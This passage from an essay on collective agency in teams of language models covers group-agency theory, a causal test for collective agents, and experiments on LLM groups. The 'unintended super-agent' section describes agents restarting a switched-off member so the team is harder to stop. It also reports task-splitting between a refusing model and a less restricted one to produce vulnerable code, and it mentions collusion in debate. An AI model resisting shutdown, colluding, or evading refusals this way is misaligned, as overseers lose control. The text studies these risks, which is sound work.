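More than one party can be responsible for an action. An employer often has to pay for harm that an employee causes at work, under a rule called *vicarious liability*. The rule exists because the employee is a separate agent, not a tool, and the employer directs and profits from the employee's actions. Timaite and Castelle mention legal scholars who think the rule could also cover AI agents, which have no money of their own to compensate anyone.

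Ferreira assigns responsibility similarly. Under a mandate, the principal is responsible for the agent's behaviour, and without one, the agent's current owner is. Dodig-Crnkovic, Basti and Holstein (2024) go further and treat responsibility as a role that people can distribute among humans and machines. That may help organise work, as when the owner makes the tester "responsible" for catching payment faults. But the tester can't refund a customer with its own money or lose its licence, so a person still has to be accountable for its work.

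The shop's owner would owe the customers their money back whether or not the team was an agent. She might then recover some of it from the freelancer, if the harness let the programmer's code go live before the tester had finished, or from a company that had sold her a model with a known weakness in payment code. To divide the loss, a court would need to know what each of them promised, could have foreseen and could have prevented, but not whether the team had goals of its own.

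## When many agents count as one

The law treats some groups as single actors. A company can own property, sign contracts and pay fines, separately from the people who work for it. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued that some organised groups really are agents, and are not just treated as such for legal convenience. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List compared such groups with AI systems.

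For List, an agent has states that represent how things are, which work as its beliefs, and states that represent how it would like things to be, which work as its goals. It can also act on its surroundings to pursue its goals in line with its beliefs. His example is a person who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen and goes to get it. This resembles Davidson's account of acting for reasons, but List doesn't require the states to be made of any particular material. Brains, circuits and organisations can all have them, and he describes a group agent as an AI system whose hardware is social.

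List also notes that people make up a company, so what they think and do determines what the company thinks and does, whereas engineers only cause an AI system to exist. A team of language models involves both relations, since the models make up the team as employees make up a company, while the engineers and the owner are not part of it. What List and Pettit say about a company and its employees is therefore relevant to a team and its models.

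### Three models vote on a patch

Suppose the checkout team must decide whether to deploy a patch, under a rule that a patch goes live only if it is both correct and safe. Its members judge as follows:

| | Correct? | Safe? | Deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | yes | yes | yes |
| Programmer | yes | no | no |
| Tester | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each member's views are consistent. But if the team adopts the majority view in every column, it holds that the patch is correct, is safe, and should not go live, which contradicts the team's own rule. Pettit calls this the *discursive dilemma*.

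Legal scholars had already found the problem in courts. Pettit's essay *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) includes a case where an appellant should get a retrial if the evidence was inadmissible or the confession was forced. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. Two judges therefore favour a retrial, although a majority rejects each ground for it. Pettit points out that the same thing can happen with three or more decision makers and two or more premises.

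If the team votes only on deployment, it rejects the patch but cannot explain why, since most members think the patch is correct and most think it is safe. If it instead votes on those two premises and applies its rule to the results, it deploys the patch against the judgment of two of its three members.

List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group judgments if it accepts any consistent judgments from the members, gives every member equal weight, and settles each question by the same rule, using only the members' answers to that question.

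Voting on the premises escapes this result because it settles deployment without counting votes on deployment. If the programmer and the tester had thought the patch was correct but unsafe, the members would still be two to one against deployment, but this time the team would reject the premise that the patch is safe and would not deploy it. The same split on deployment can therefore lead to opposite decisions, so nobody can work out the team's verdict on deployment from the members' verdicts on it alone.

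A third premise, such as whether the team could reverse the patch later, can widen the gap further. If each member rejects a different premise, all three premises pass by two votes to one, and the team deploys a patch that none of its members would deploy.

So a group can hold a position that no member holds, but this doesn't make the group an agent. A ten-line script with no goals could count the votes and apply the rule. Anyone who knew how each member voted on each premise could predict the outcome with simple arithmetic, so the group's position isn't even weakly emergent on Bedau's definition. List accepts that the members' attitudes, taken together, determine the group's. He denies only that the members' attitudes on a single question determine the group's attitude on that question.

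The team would look more like an agent if its verdict guided what it did later. Suppose it records that the patch is fit for use, and a week later the members plan an extension that relies on the patch, although none of them would have approved the patch alone. The record would then work much like a belief, because the team formed it from evidence and acts on it.

Members of real groups usually talk before they vote. Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, argue that List and Pettit's formal conditions don't naturally describe how groups form judgments, and they doubt that irreducible group agents are as common as List and Pettit suggest. Discussion can remove the dilemma. If the tester shows the programmer a convincing security test, the programmer changes its verdict on safety and a majority favours deployment. Anthropic's generator and evaluator agreed on their standard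 for finished work through this kind of exchange. The dilemma is more likely in a team whose members send separate verdicts to a coordinator and never read one another's reasons.

### Is it only a way of speaking?

List argues that our best explanations of some groups have to treat the group as an agent. Economists explain what firms do by modelling each firm as a rational actor, and political scientists modelled the Cold War as a game between two players, the United States and the Soviet Union. If we need to ascribe a property to something to explain its behaviour, he says, we have provisional grounds for thinking it really has the property. We believe in gravity for the same kind of reason. This is his reply to a sceptic who says that "Microsoft intends to increase profits" is shorthand for what its managers or shareholders intend.

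This argument covers only some groups. Ascribing a goal to the pedestrians who happen to be on a street explains nothing. List also excludes workers on strike and villagers who cooperate on a shared project, because he thinks the individuals are still the agents, even if they share an intention. But List thinks a company whose directors are fighting over its strategy can still be an agent if treating it as one remains the best way to explain what it does. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) contrasts List and Pettit's theory with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's evolutionary account of how people come to coordinate their intentions.

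Moen accepts that combining people's judgments can produce inconsistencies but disputes that this shows the group to be a real agent. One reason for scepticism is that members can vote strategically. In the table, the programmer opposes the patch because it thinks the patch is unsafe, but it will lose the vote on safety. If it votes that the patch is incorrect, despite believing otherwise, that premise fails and the team rejects the patch. Someone who looked only at the group would conclude that the team doubted the patch's correctness, and would miss the better explanation that one member was trying to stop a patch it thought was unsafe.

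List's argument also depends on how well we can explain a group's behavior through its members, and such explanations may be easier to find for language models than for people. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) investigates which measurements of a single agent would let researchers predict what a whole population does, such as whether a post spreads. A researcher can describe a social situation to a model in a prompt and repeat the prompt enough times to estimate the probability of each answer. People may behave differently outside the laboratory, but a model given the same prompt in the population has the same probability of giving each answer. The researcher still has to learn, for example, whether an agent responds to the number or the fraction of its contacts who shared the post. This approach does not require the population to have a goal.

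Sharing a post is a small decision, but the agents that wrote a compiler worked from files produced earlier in the project, so the relevant prompts did not exist until it was well under way. The only way to predict such a team in advance may be to treat it as trying to get the tests to pass. List would count that as a reason to call the team an agent, while a sceptic would say it only reflects the limits of what we can compute.

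### Agents in a causal game

Under List's theory, we judge informally whether a group behaves like one agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives a mathematical test. It represents a situation as a *causal game*, a diagram of decisions, chance events and payoffs, with arrows showing what affects what. Each variable has a *mechanism*, the rule that determines its value. For a chance event, the mechanism is a set of probabilities, and for a decision, it is the decision-maker's policy.

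An agent's policy must suit its circumstances, so merely reacting is not enough. The thermostat with the crossed wires fails this requirement because its rule stays the same when its signal starts cooling the room. This idea comes from Kenton and colleagues and also underlies functional agency.

To define it exactly, let $\tilde{s}$ be a policy, let $\tilde{c}$ be the context, meaning all the other mechanisms, and let $U$ be a *utility*, a number that measures how good an outcome is. A decision-maker is an agent with utility $U$ if, in every context, it follows a policy from the set

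$$\arg\max_{\tilde{s}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{s},\tilde{c}}[U],$$

which contains the policies with the highest expected utility. Game theorists call such a policy a best response. The framework also allows other standards of rationality, including ones that accept a nearly optimal policy.

This definition is too broad. If $U$ is zero whatever happens, every policy is equally good, and a brick counts as an agent that is indifferent to everything. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a *non-trivial* agent as one whose rule differs between at least two contexts, which excludes the brick and the thermostat.

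However, the test doesn't exclude everything it should. A faulty thermostat that pointlessly changes its rule whenever someone rewires the house counts as a non-trivial agent if its utility is constant, because the new rule is then as good as the old one. Anyone applying the test also needs to choose a utility that rules out some of the things the system could have done, preferably before seeing what it does.

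Researchers who study groups of language models face a similar problem. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) concerns a game in which players must give up some of their own resources to prevent a loss to the whole group. If the prompt states the target and the number of rounds, a model can look cooperative just by dividing the burden equally. Its choices may match those of a model that considers how serious the loss would be. To tell the two apart, researchers have to vary the stakes and see whether the contributions change.

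The next step is to compare two models of the same system. One is detailed and includes every member. The other is simple and has a single decision-maker in place of the group. A translation connects them: $\tau$ summarises the detailed variables $V$ as the simple variables $V^*$, and $\omega$ converts each intervention $\tilde{y}$, a change that someone makes to the detailed mechanisms, into a change in the simple model. The simple model is a valid *abstraction* if, for every intervention that the translation covers,

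$$P_{\tilde{y}}(\tau(V)) = P^*_{\omega(\tilde{y})}(V^*).$$

We get the same probabilities whether we change the detailed model and then summarise the result, or translate the change into the simple model and run that. If the simple model's single decision-maker is a non-trivial agent, we can view the group as a collective agent.

### The actor and the critic

Jørgensen and colleagues apply this to the *actor-critic* method, a common way of training software by reward. One component, the actor, chooses actions, and the other, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring. The critic's utility depends on the accuracy of its predictions, and the actor's utility is the reward the critic predicts for the chosen action. So neither component's utility is the reward itself.

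Suppose the shop uses such a system when a payment stalls. The actor can show the customer "please wait" (action 0) or "try another card" (action 1). The reward is a completed order. Let $s_a$ be the probability that the customer changes cards after action $a$, and let $r_0$ and $r_1$ be the probabilities that the order goes through on the old card and on a new one. An accurate critic predicts

$$Q(a) = (1 - s_a)\,r_0 + s_a\,r_1.$$

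Say that 20 per cent of customers change cards after "please wait" and 80 per cent do so after "try another card". Orders go through 10 per cent of the time on the old card and 90 per cent of the time on a new one. Then

$$Q(0) = 0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.26,$$
$$Q(1) = 0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.74,$$

and the actor shows "try another card".

Now a fault at the card network blocks every order on a new card, so $r_1$ falls from 0.9 to 0. The old card still works 10 per cent of the time. The critic's best predictions become $0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.08$ for "please wait" and $0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.02$ for "try another card", so the actor switches to "please wait". The whole system changes its choice because the reward changed, as a single agent trying to complete orders would.

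Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this match holds for any values of the four probabilities. The one-agent model also explains why the system steers customers toward one card or the other, even though a standard analysis of the diagram suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has an incentive to influence what the customer does. Kenton and colleagues had suggested drawing the system as one agent but hadn't shown why that was legitimate.

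The one-agent model matches the group only under some interventions. It has no variable for the critic, so it can't represent a change to the critic. If an engineer froze the critic's predictions at 0.26 and 0.74, the actor would keep recommending another card throughout the fault, while the one-agent model would predict a switch. A group may therefore behave as one agent when its surroundings change but not when someone interferes with a member.

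### Sharing a goal is not enough

The actor and critic act as one although their utilities differ. Two agents with the same utility can fail to do so.

Suppose the programmer and the tester must each choose the old or the new version of a payment library. The result is worth 1 to each if they both choose the old version, 2 if they both choose the new one, and 0 if they choose different versions. If both are using the old version, neither can do better by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent choosing for both would always pick the new version. Since the pair has two stable outcomes and the single agent has only one, the one-agent model is not a valid abstraction of the pair.

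The answer changes if each member assumes that the other will adapt to its choice. Both then pick the new version, and we can view them as one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues call this *first mover* rationality. They suggest that alternatives to best response may be especially relevant for AI agents, which might interact with copies of themselves or have access to one another's parameters. In the shop, a message proposing the new version would probably be enough to get both members to pick it.

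They also prove that a group can't be a non-trivial agent if each member follows a rule that stays the same whatever happens to the other mechanisms, because the group's combined rule then can't change either. The proof assumes that the simple model doesn't merge different pieces of information the group acts on, and that every change in the simple model corresponds to some possible change in the detailed one.

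One possible use is in *debate*, a proposed safety method in which models argue against each other so that a judge can find the truth. The method fails if the debaters secretly work together. Jørgensen and colleagues hope results of this kind could help provide assurance that they don't.

The result's implications for ordinary language models are less clear. A model's weights usually stay fixed while it works. If we treat everything it reads as input to one unchanging rule, the result seems to exclude any team made of such models. But a model that reads about the fault at the card network may adopt a new policy for stalled payments. If we count that policy as its rule, the rule has changed and the result doesn't apply. The mathematics doesn't determine which description to use, so anyone who claims to have ruled out collective agency in a team of models would need to justify their choice.

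### Countries as single agents

Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how well a one-agent description fits under different ways of voting. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizen $i$ of country $c$ has the utility

$$U_{ci} = a_{ci}\,q_c - b_{ci}\,q_c^2 - d_{ci}\,Q_W^2,$$

where $q_c$ is the country's own pollution and $Q_W$ is the world total. Pollution at home brings a benefit, such as cheap energy, and a cost that grows faster than the benefit. The last term is the harm from everyone's pollution together.

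The interventions lowered citizens' liking for pollution, as a tax or a campaign might. For each one, Jørgensen and colleagues calculated the outcome in the detailed model, where the citizens vote and the countries respond to one another. They then replaced each country with a single agent whose utility had the same form as a citizen's. They trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to map changes in the citizens' preferences to changes in the country's, and tested it on 500 others.

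They compared three voting procedures. *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* (VCG) voting chooses the level with the highest total utility for the citizens and uses payments to make honesty worthwhile. *Median voting* takes the middle vote. *Random dictator* picks one citizen and follows that person's preferences. The baseline in the table is the error from assuming that the intervention changed nothing:

| Procedure | Baseline error | Error of one-agent model | Compared with baseline |
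|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9.3% higher |

The VCG result is mainly a check on the method. A perfect one-agent model had to exist because the sum of the citizens' utilities has the same form as the utility given to the country. The median voting result is more informative because nothing guaranteed a good fit.

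If a randomly chosen dictator makes each of a country's decisions, each decision is rational because it is that person's best response. The country doesn't behave like one agent across decisions, however, because a different person may be in charge next time. Something similar could happen in a team of models if a coordinator sent each difficult decision to a randomly chosen member with its own priorities. Part of the error in predicting such a group's decisions is due to chance, since no method could predict whom the draw would select.

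These figures don't show that we need to think of the countries as agents. The baseline is easy to beat because it ignores the intervention. A neural network that predicted pollution directly from the citizens' preferences, with no country-level utility, might do just as well as the one-agent model. Jørgensen and colleagues offer the simulation as a proof of concept, and it does show that we can measure how well the one-agent model fits. To support List's argument for the reality of group agents, that model would have to beat a good model without a group agent.

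### Firms and markets

A firm and a market can contain the same people and coordinate the same work, but only the firm is a good candidate for an agent under List's conditions. A firm keeps accounts that represent how the business is doing and budgets that represent what it aims for. When the two diverge, somebody has the job of noticing and changing the plan. In a market, buyers and sellers each look after their own affairs. When frost ruins a coffee harvest, the price of coffee rises and some people drink tea instead, but nobody has to compare the market with a plan for it.

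The behavioural test draws this line less clearly. In an idealised competitive market, trade settles at the quantity that maximises the combined gain of buyers and sellers. An economist could therefore predict the response to the frost by treating the market as one agent that maximises that gain. Jørgensen and colleagues mention markets as an example of a group that might count as a unified team without a leader or shared objectives.

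A market stops resembling a single agent when it stops being competitive. If one coffee roaster buys up its rivals and raises its prices, trade falls below the best level. Competitors may eventually enter, but only if they can profit. But if a firm's warehouse manager held back stock to enrich himself, his superiors would try to stop him because he was harming the firm. So a market acts like a single agent under a narrower range of interventions than a well-run firm does.

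The checkout team is organised like a small firm, because the planner keeps a task list for the whole job and revises it when the tester reports a fault. Thousands of shopping assistants, each bargaining for a different customer, would be more like a market. The difference comes from how the models are connected, and the same model could work in either arrangement.

### The unintended super-agent

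The main concern behind this framework was safety. A developer might combine several modest systems and unintentionally create a *super-agent* with goals and abilities that none of them has.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives reasons to think that many superintelligent systems would not inevitably act as one, although discussions of the subject had often assumed they would. Drexler expected advanced AI to develop as a growing collection of services, such as translation, engineering design and the development of further services. He argued that a system composed of rational agents need not maximise any utility function, and that collusion between AI systems is fragile and easy to disrupt. Organising AI as services could therefore provide very general abilities without creating a single powerful agent.

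The payment library example supports Drexler, because even a shared utility did not make two agents act as one. But the actor and critic example shows the risk of relying too heavily on his argument. An engineer who inspected both components would find that completing orders was not the objective of either, and might wrongly conclude that it was not the system's objective. Drexler himself thought that the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour needed further study.

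*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes one way a super-agent could form. Agents that work together may come to depend on one another, so that keeping the group running becomes useful for the task, even if none of them would try to preserve itself on its own. For example, the planner might restart the tester every time someone switches it off, because the task list requires a test before each release. The owner's goal would fully explain the restarts, but she would still find the team harder to stop. The paper also suggests that AI agents might form a higher-level agent more easily than simpler systems, because they can share information, copy themselves and update their behaviour.

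Dangerous abilities can emerge without a super-agent. The same report describes an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), who combined a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker model that had fewer restrictions. They split each task and sent each part to the model that could and would do it. Each model alone succeeded in generating vulnerable code less than 3 per cent of the time, while the combination succeeded 43 per cent of the time. This supports the claim that combined models can gain dangerous abilities, but not the claim that they form a single agent, since the goal and the plan came from the person misusing them.

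### Applying the test to language models

Jørgensen and colleagues discuss language models only as a possible application of their framework, and as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published a study that applies it to a team of language models. The work on networks of agents and on collective risk addresses related problems without using the framework.

For the checkout team, researchers could start with a utility that subtracts one point for each failed checkout and ten for each double charge. They would then slow the bank's replies, change the penalty for double charges in the owner's instructions, or replace the tester with a weaker model. The one-agent model would have to predict how the team's behaviour changed in each case, including cases not used to build it. The researchers should also compare it with a model of the three members separately and with a fixed checklist that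 ignores the circumstances.

To do this, the researchers would have to repeat every intervention many times, because the team's behaviour varies from run to run. The probabilities would never match exactly, so the researchers would need to decide how close is close enough. The framework also describes situations in which each member's policy already fits the others'. Agents that are still learning may not reach such a state, and can cycle through the same strategies indefinitely.

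A good fit would support the claim that the team is a single agent, but it wouldn't show whose goal the team was pursuing. The utility function that best predicted the team's behaviour might just be the owner's instruction in numerical form. The test also depends only on behaviour, so it would give the same result if a person were secretly making all the team's decisions.

List disagrees with Dennett, for whom being an agent just means being usefully predictable as one. List thinks that successful prediction is only evidence that a system has states that work as beliefs and goals. The checkout team's shared folder is an obvious place to look for such states. If someone quietly changed the target in the task list overnight, and all three members worked toward the new target the next morning, the entry in the list would be working as the team's goal.

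## What controlled experiments show about groups of models

In experiments on groups of language models, researchers have looked for information in a group's behaviour that no member's behaviour contains, watched groups settle on shared conventions, and compared the moral judgements of models in discussion with those of models alone. A group usually does far more computing than a single model, so it matters how well one model does with the same amount of computing.

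### Information that only the pair holds

Take two random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and ask whether they differ. There are four equally likely cases:

| First bit | Second bit | Do they differ? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | no |

At the start, "yes" and "no" are equally likely, so learning the answer gives one bit of information. If we learn that the first bit is 0, the top two rows remain. One says "no" and the other "yes", so the two answers are still equally likely. The second bit alone doesn't help either, but both bits together determine the answer.

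Let $Y$ be the answer, and let the *mutual information* $I(X;Y)$ be the amount by which learning $X$ reduces our uncertainty about $Y$. Then

$$I(X_1;Y) = 0, \qquad I(X_2;Y) = 0, \qquad I(X_1,X_2;Y) = 1.$$

The whole bit lies in the pair. Information that several sources give only jointly is *synergy*. Its opposite is *redundancy*. If both bits were copies of the answer, either would give it and the other would add nothing. In general, what two sources tell us about a target divides into four parts:

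$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = \text{unique}_1 + \text{unique}_2 + \text{redundancy} + \text{synergy}.$$

Looking only at pairs can also miss synergy. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives the example of three random bits and the question of whether they contain an odd number of ones. Knowing one or two of the bits doesn't help answer the question, but knowing all three gives the answer.

A staircase light with a switch at each end works like the two bits, since the position of one switch doesn't tell you whether the light is on. The two switches and the lamp are not an agent, so synergy can show that a group is more than an aggregate, but a group needs more than synergy to be an agent.

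### Ten models guess a sum

Christoph Riedl looked for synergy among language models in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*. In his experiment, ten copies of GPT-4.1 each chose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The only feedback after each round was whether the total was too high or too low. The models were not shown one another's guesses or told how many players there were.

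Ten copies that all follow the same sensible strategy will usually fail. Suppose their guesses must add up to 137. The total is 140 if everyone guesses 14 and 130 if everyone guesses 13, so the group alternates between too high and too low. They could succeed if seven guessed 14 and three guessed 13, but they would have to arrive at this split without talking.

Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The *persona* prompt also gave each player an invented character, such as a quantum computing engineer in Berlin. The third prompt kept the personas and told players to think about what the others might guess. Psychologists call the ability to do this *theory of mind*.

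One of his measures takes the players two at a time and calculates the synergy in what their current guesses reveal about their next ones. Another uses the group's error $V$, the amount by which the total misses the target:

$$S = I(V_t;V_{t+1}) - \sum_k I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1}).$$

Here $X_{k,t}$ is player $k$'s guess in round $t$ minus an equal share of the target. $S$ is positive if the group's current error gives more information about its next error than the sum of what each player's guess gives separately. Redundancy lowers $S$ because the sum counts the same information once for every player who has it. A third measure is how much the guesses of three players together reveal about the group's next error. Riedl compared these measures with their values on shuffled data to allow for chance.

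By the pair measure, 32 per cent of the groups had significant synergy, compared with about 5 per cent expected by chance. The share was 37 per cent with the plain prompt, 44 per cent with personas and 18 per cent with the theory-of-mind prompt. By the error measure, 3.5 per cent of groups had a significant result when tested individually, fewer than expected by chance, but a test that pooled all the groups was highly significant.

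On the measure for three players, the players' guesses reliably predicted the group's next error only in the theory-of-mind groups. Guesses from pairs predicted it about as well as guesses from triplets, so the players seem to have aligned with one another rather than formed a complex three-way pattern. Riedl concludes that such a group is a "dynamically stable, integrated, goal-directed unit".

That conclusion is less secure than the finding that some synergy exists. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three bins instead of two and removed simple trends over time, only the theory-of-mind groups lacked significant pair synergy. When he instead subtracted the behaviour of players who mechanically halve the range, only those groups had it. Riedl prefers the second correction because it removes what independent players would do anyway. But the result needs to be replicated, because it reverses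 with the choice of baseline.

In the third prompt, the experimenter also told players to "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group". He therefore requested complementary roles, though he didn't say who should guess high or low.

Better coordination did not clearly produce better results. The three prompts had similar success rates, and neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself. Groups that had both did better, which suggests that players need to differ from one another while still pulling in the same direction. The other models Riedl tested, with 100 groups for each prompt, succeeded at these rates:

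| Model | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 | 51% | 71% | 58% |

The smallest model mostly stayed stuck in the cycle of overshooting and undershooting. When told that 8 was too low and 9 too high, Qwen3 kept rereading the instructions for a way to find a whole number in between. Riedl had to add a line telling it to repeat its last guess if it kept going back and forth. All four models showed pair synergy when he pooled the groups, but on the error measure the pooled test was significant only for Llama 70B and Qwen3.

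Riedl acknowledges that he used only one task, that the games were too short to make information easy to estimate, and that his pair measure misses synergy of the three-bit kind. He also says that synergy doesn't imply sophisticated cognition, since it arises in much simpler systems. He didn't try to show that a group beats a single model, and on this task it couldn't, because one player who controlled the whole total could find any target from 0 to 500 in at most nine guesses by repeatedly halving the range.

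The experiment supports a modest version of the capability claim, because the groups had a structure that no player had alone. It gives only a little support to the single-agent claim, because every prompt stated the goal, and Riedl didn't change the goal or disable a player during a game to see whether the rest would compensate.

### Conventions that nobody proposed

Larger populations of models can develop shared habits without being instructed to. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested this with a *naming game*. In each step, the software picks two models at random, and each chooses a name from the same list. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Each model receives a record of its last five encounters, but its prompt describes a two-player game and doesn't mention a population.

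In groups of 24 with ten possible names to choose from, all members eventually used the same name. This happened within about fifteen rounds for three of the four models tested, and took longer for Llama 2, the oldest. Groups of up to 200 also reached agreement. No member had the goal of producing a group-wide convention or any way to detect that one existed.

The groups also favoured particular names. Choosing between the letters Q and M, a Llama 3 model with an empty memory picked M in 2,435 of 5,000 trials, slightly less than half. Yet all 40 groups of this model settled on M. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also had no initial preference, chose M in 26 of 40 runs. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a *collective bias* because it appears in groups whose members seem unbiased when tested alone.

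The bias comes from how the models respond to their memories. After a match, a Llama 3.1 model almost always repeated the name it had just played, and after a mismatch it almost always switched. But if it had played M against Q, switched to Q, and then met a partner playing M, it chose M next 85 per cent of the time. With the letters exchanged, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. Small asymmetries like this add up over many encounters.

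So the members were unbiased only in their first move. A researcher who tested a single model with every possible memory would find the asymmetry without assembling a group. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) did something close to this in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. They recorded one model's probability of choosing each word for every memory it could have, then used those probabilities to simulate large populations.

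The simulations covered four models and eleven pairs of words, many of them socially sensitive. Interaction sometimes strengthened a model's initial preference, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created a preference where there had been none. Given "her" and "his", groups of Qwen and Phi settled on "her" while groups of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his", although the individual models had nearly identical first choices. The result also depended on group size. Individual Llama models leaned toward "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more leaned toward "gay".

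Small groups are at the mercy of early luck. In larger ones the luck averages out, and beyond some size every run that reaches agreement reaches the same one. That size ranged from two models to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. For very large populations, Flint and colleagues could predict the outcome from an equation:

$$\frac{ds_k}{dt} = \sum_{i,j} P(i,j \to k)\, s_i s_j \; - \; s_k.$$

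Here $s_k$ is the share of models with memory $k$, and $P(i,j \to k)$ is the probability that a model with memory $i$ will have memory $k$ after meeting one with memory $j$. The sum counts models that arrive at memory $k$, and the last term counts those whose memories change. The outcome is a good example of weak emergence in Chalmers's looser sense, because few people would guess it from a model's first choice. It is a less clear example in Bedau's sense, because one can solve the equation without simulating individual encounters.

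Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how easily a minority could overturn a convention. They began with a group that had long agreed on one letter and replaced some members with models that always played the other. The table gives the smallest minority that converted everyone else:

| Model | Group size | To overturn the stronger convention | To overturn the weaker convention |
|---|---|---|---|
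| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Groups of Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker letter without any minority, so their figure is zero. The figure at the other extreme, 67 per cent, is a majority. In a similar experiment with people, a minority of about 25 per cent was enough.

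Barrie and Törnberg objected in 2025 that the models may have recognised the game from their training data and reproduced its known outcome. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli replied that the models didn't appear to recognise the game (*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, 2025). Every model they questioned described a game against a single opponent. Keeping the first name that works is a good strategy in a two-player game, but in a population it would leave different pairs using different names. Knowledge of the game also wouldn't explain why a few members that kept using a different name could overturn a settled convention.

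The reply is convincing about the group's behaviour, but the objection somewhat weakens any claim that the group's members are highly capable. In mathematical models of the naming game, agents reach agreement just by keeping a list of words and shortening it after a match. Forming a convention therefore takes very little intelligence, and whether the language models recognised the game hardly affects what the result means for agency.

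The result supports the capability claim, because no single member can have a convention, but it doesn't show that the group pursues a goal. A convention resists small disturbances, but a marble in a bowl also rolls back when someone nudges it. It would be better evidence of a goal if the members found a new way to protect the convention when the old way stopped working, for example by refusing to play with the stubborn minority, but the game didn't allow this.

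### Moral judgements in company

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested whether discussion changes a model's moral judgements. The researchers gave six models dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule to benefit more people, such as pushing one person to their death to save five. Each model rated the act's acceptability from 1 to 7, first alone and then in groups of two or three copies of itself. The groups talked for six rounds and tried to agree, and afterwards each copy reflected privately.

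Group discussion led models to rate harmful acts as more acceptable when the harm was direct and personal, multiplying the odds of a higher rating by about 1.8. Groups of two and three did not differ significantly. All six models shifted, though GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. The effect was largest for Gemma 3, whose odds of a higher rating rose about fivefold. Ratings did not change significantly for impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch that diverts a danger toward one person.

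Groups of people shift in the same direction, and recent research attributes this to greater attention to consequences. No single explanation fit all the models. On one questionnaire, five of the six models (all but Qwen3) became more willing to accept harm as a means to a good end. GPT-4.1 became more willing to break rules when the benefits were large, and Llama 3.3 sometimes became more favourable even to acts with worse outcomes. Keshmirian and colleagues also report greater impartiality across the models taken together, but their estimates for individual models show no significant increase for any and a significant decrease for three.

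This finding is useful for safety testing, because someone who tested only single models would underestimate how readily a group accepts harm. It is weaker evidence of emergent agency than the naming game. The judgements belonged to the individual copies, and a person who leaves a meeting with a changed opinion hasn't become part of a larger agent. A single model could also give a more utilitarian judgement.

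The comparison also doesn't show what caused the shift, because the models in groups argued for six rounds and the solo models reflected on each dilemma without arguing. A fairer control would have one model argue with itself for six rounds. If its ratings rose by the same amount, the shift would be due to the extra deliberation rather than to the other participants.

### The same budget for one model

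This problem affects most reports that teams outperform single models. Suppose five models debate for three rounds. They produce fifteen answers, and in the later rounds each also has to read what the other four wrote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for how many independent answers would cost the same. With $K$ models and $T$ rounds it is

$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r,$$

where $r$ is the share of an independent answer's cost that goes on writing it rather than on reading the question. For this debate, $k = 15 + 40r$, which is 35 if reading and writing cost the same. In his own experiment a debate of this size cost as much as about 22 independent answers. Comparing it with one quick answer would be like comparing a committee's report with one member's first reaction.

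One strong member could also be doing all the work. This isn't a concern if the members are copies of one model, but a team from several companies might succeed because it contains the best model, and that model might do better without its colleagues. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose a ratio that deals with both problems:

$$\Gamma = \frac{\Phi_M}{\Phi_S}.$$

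$\Phi_M$ is the team's performance, and $\Phi_S$ is the best performance a single agent can achieve with the team's whole budget. A ratio $\Phi_M/\Phi_S$ above 1 would mean that collaboration itself had helped. If the team solved 60 per cent of its tasks and the single agent 63 per cent, the ratio would be about 0.95. Fan and colleagues propose this measure but report no results for it. Others have made similar comparisons.

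Choi and colleagues compared debate with voting across 14 combinations of model and test, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed their figures. A single answer was right 67.0 per cent of the time. Five models that debated were right 71.5 per cent of the time, but a majority vote on the answers they gave before debating was right 74.7 per cent of the time. The improvement came from having five answers, and discussion reduced it.

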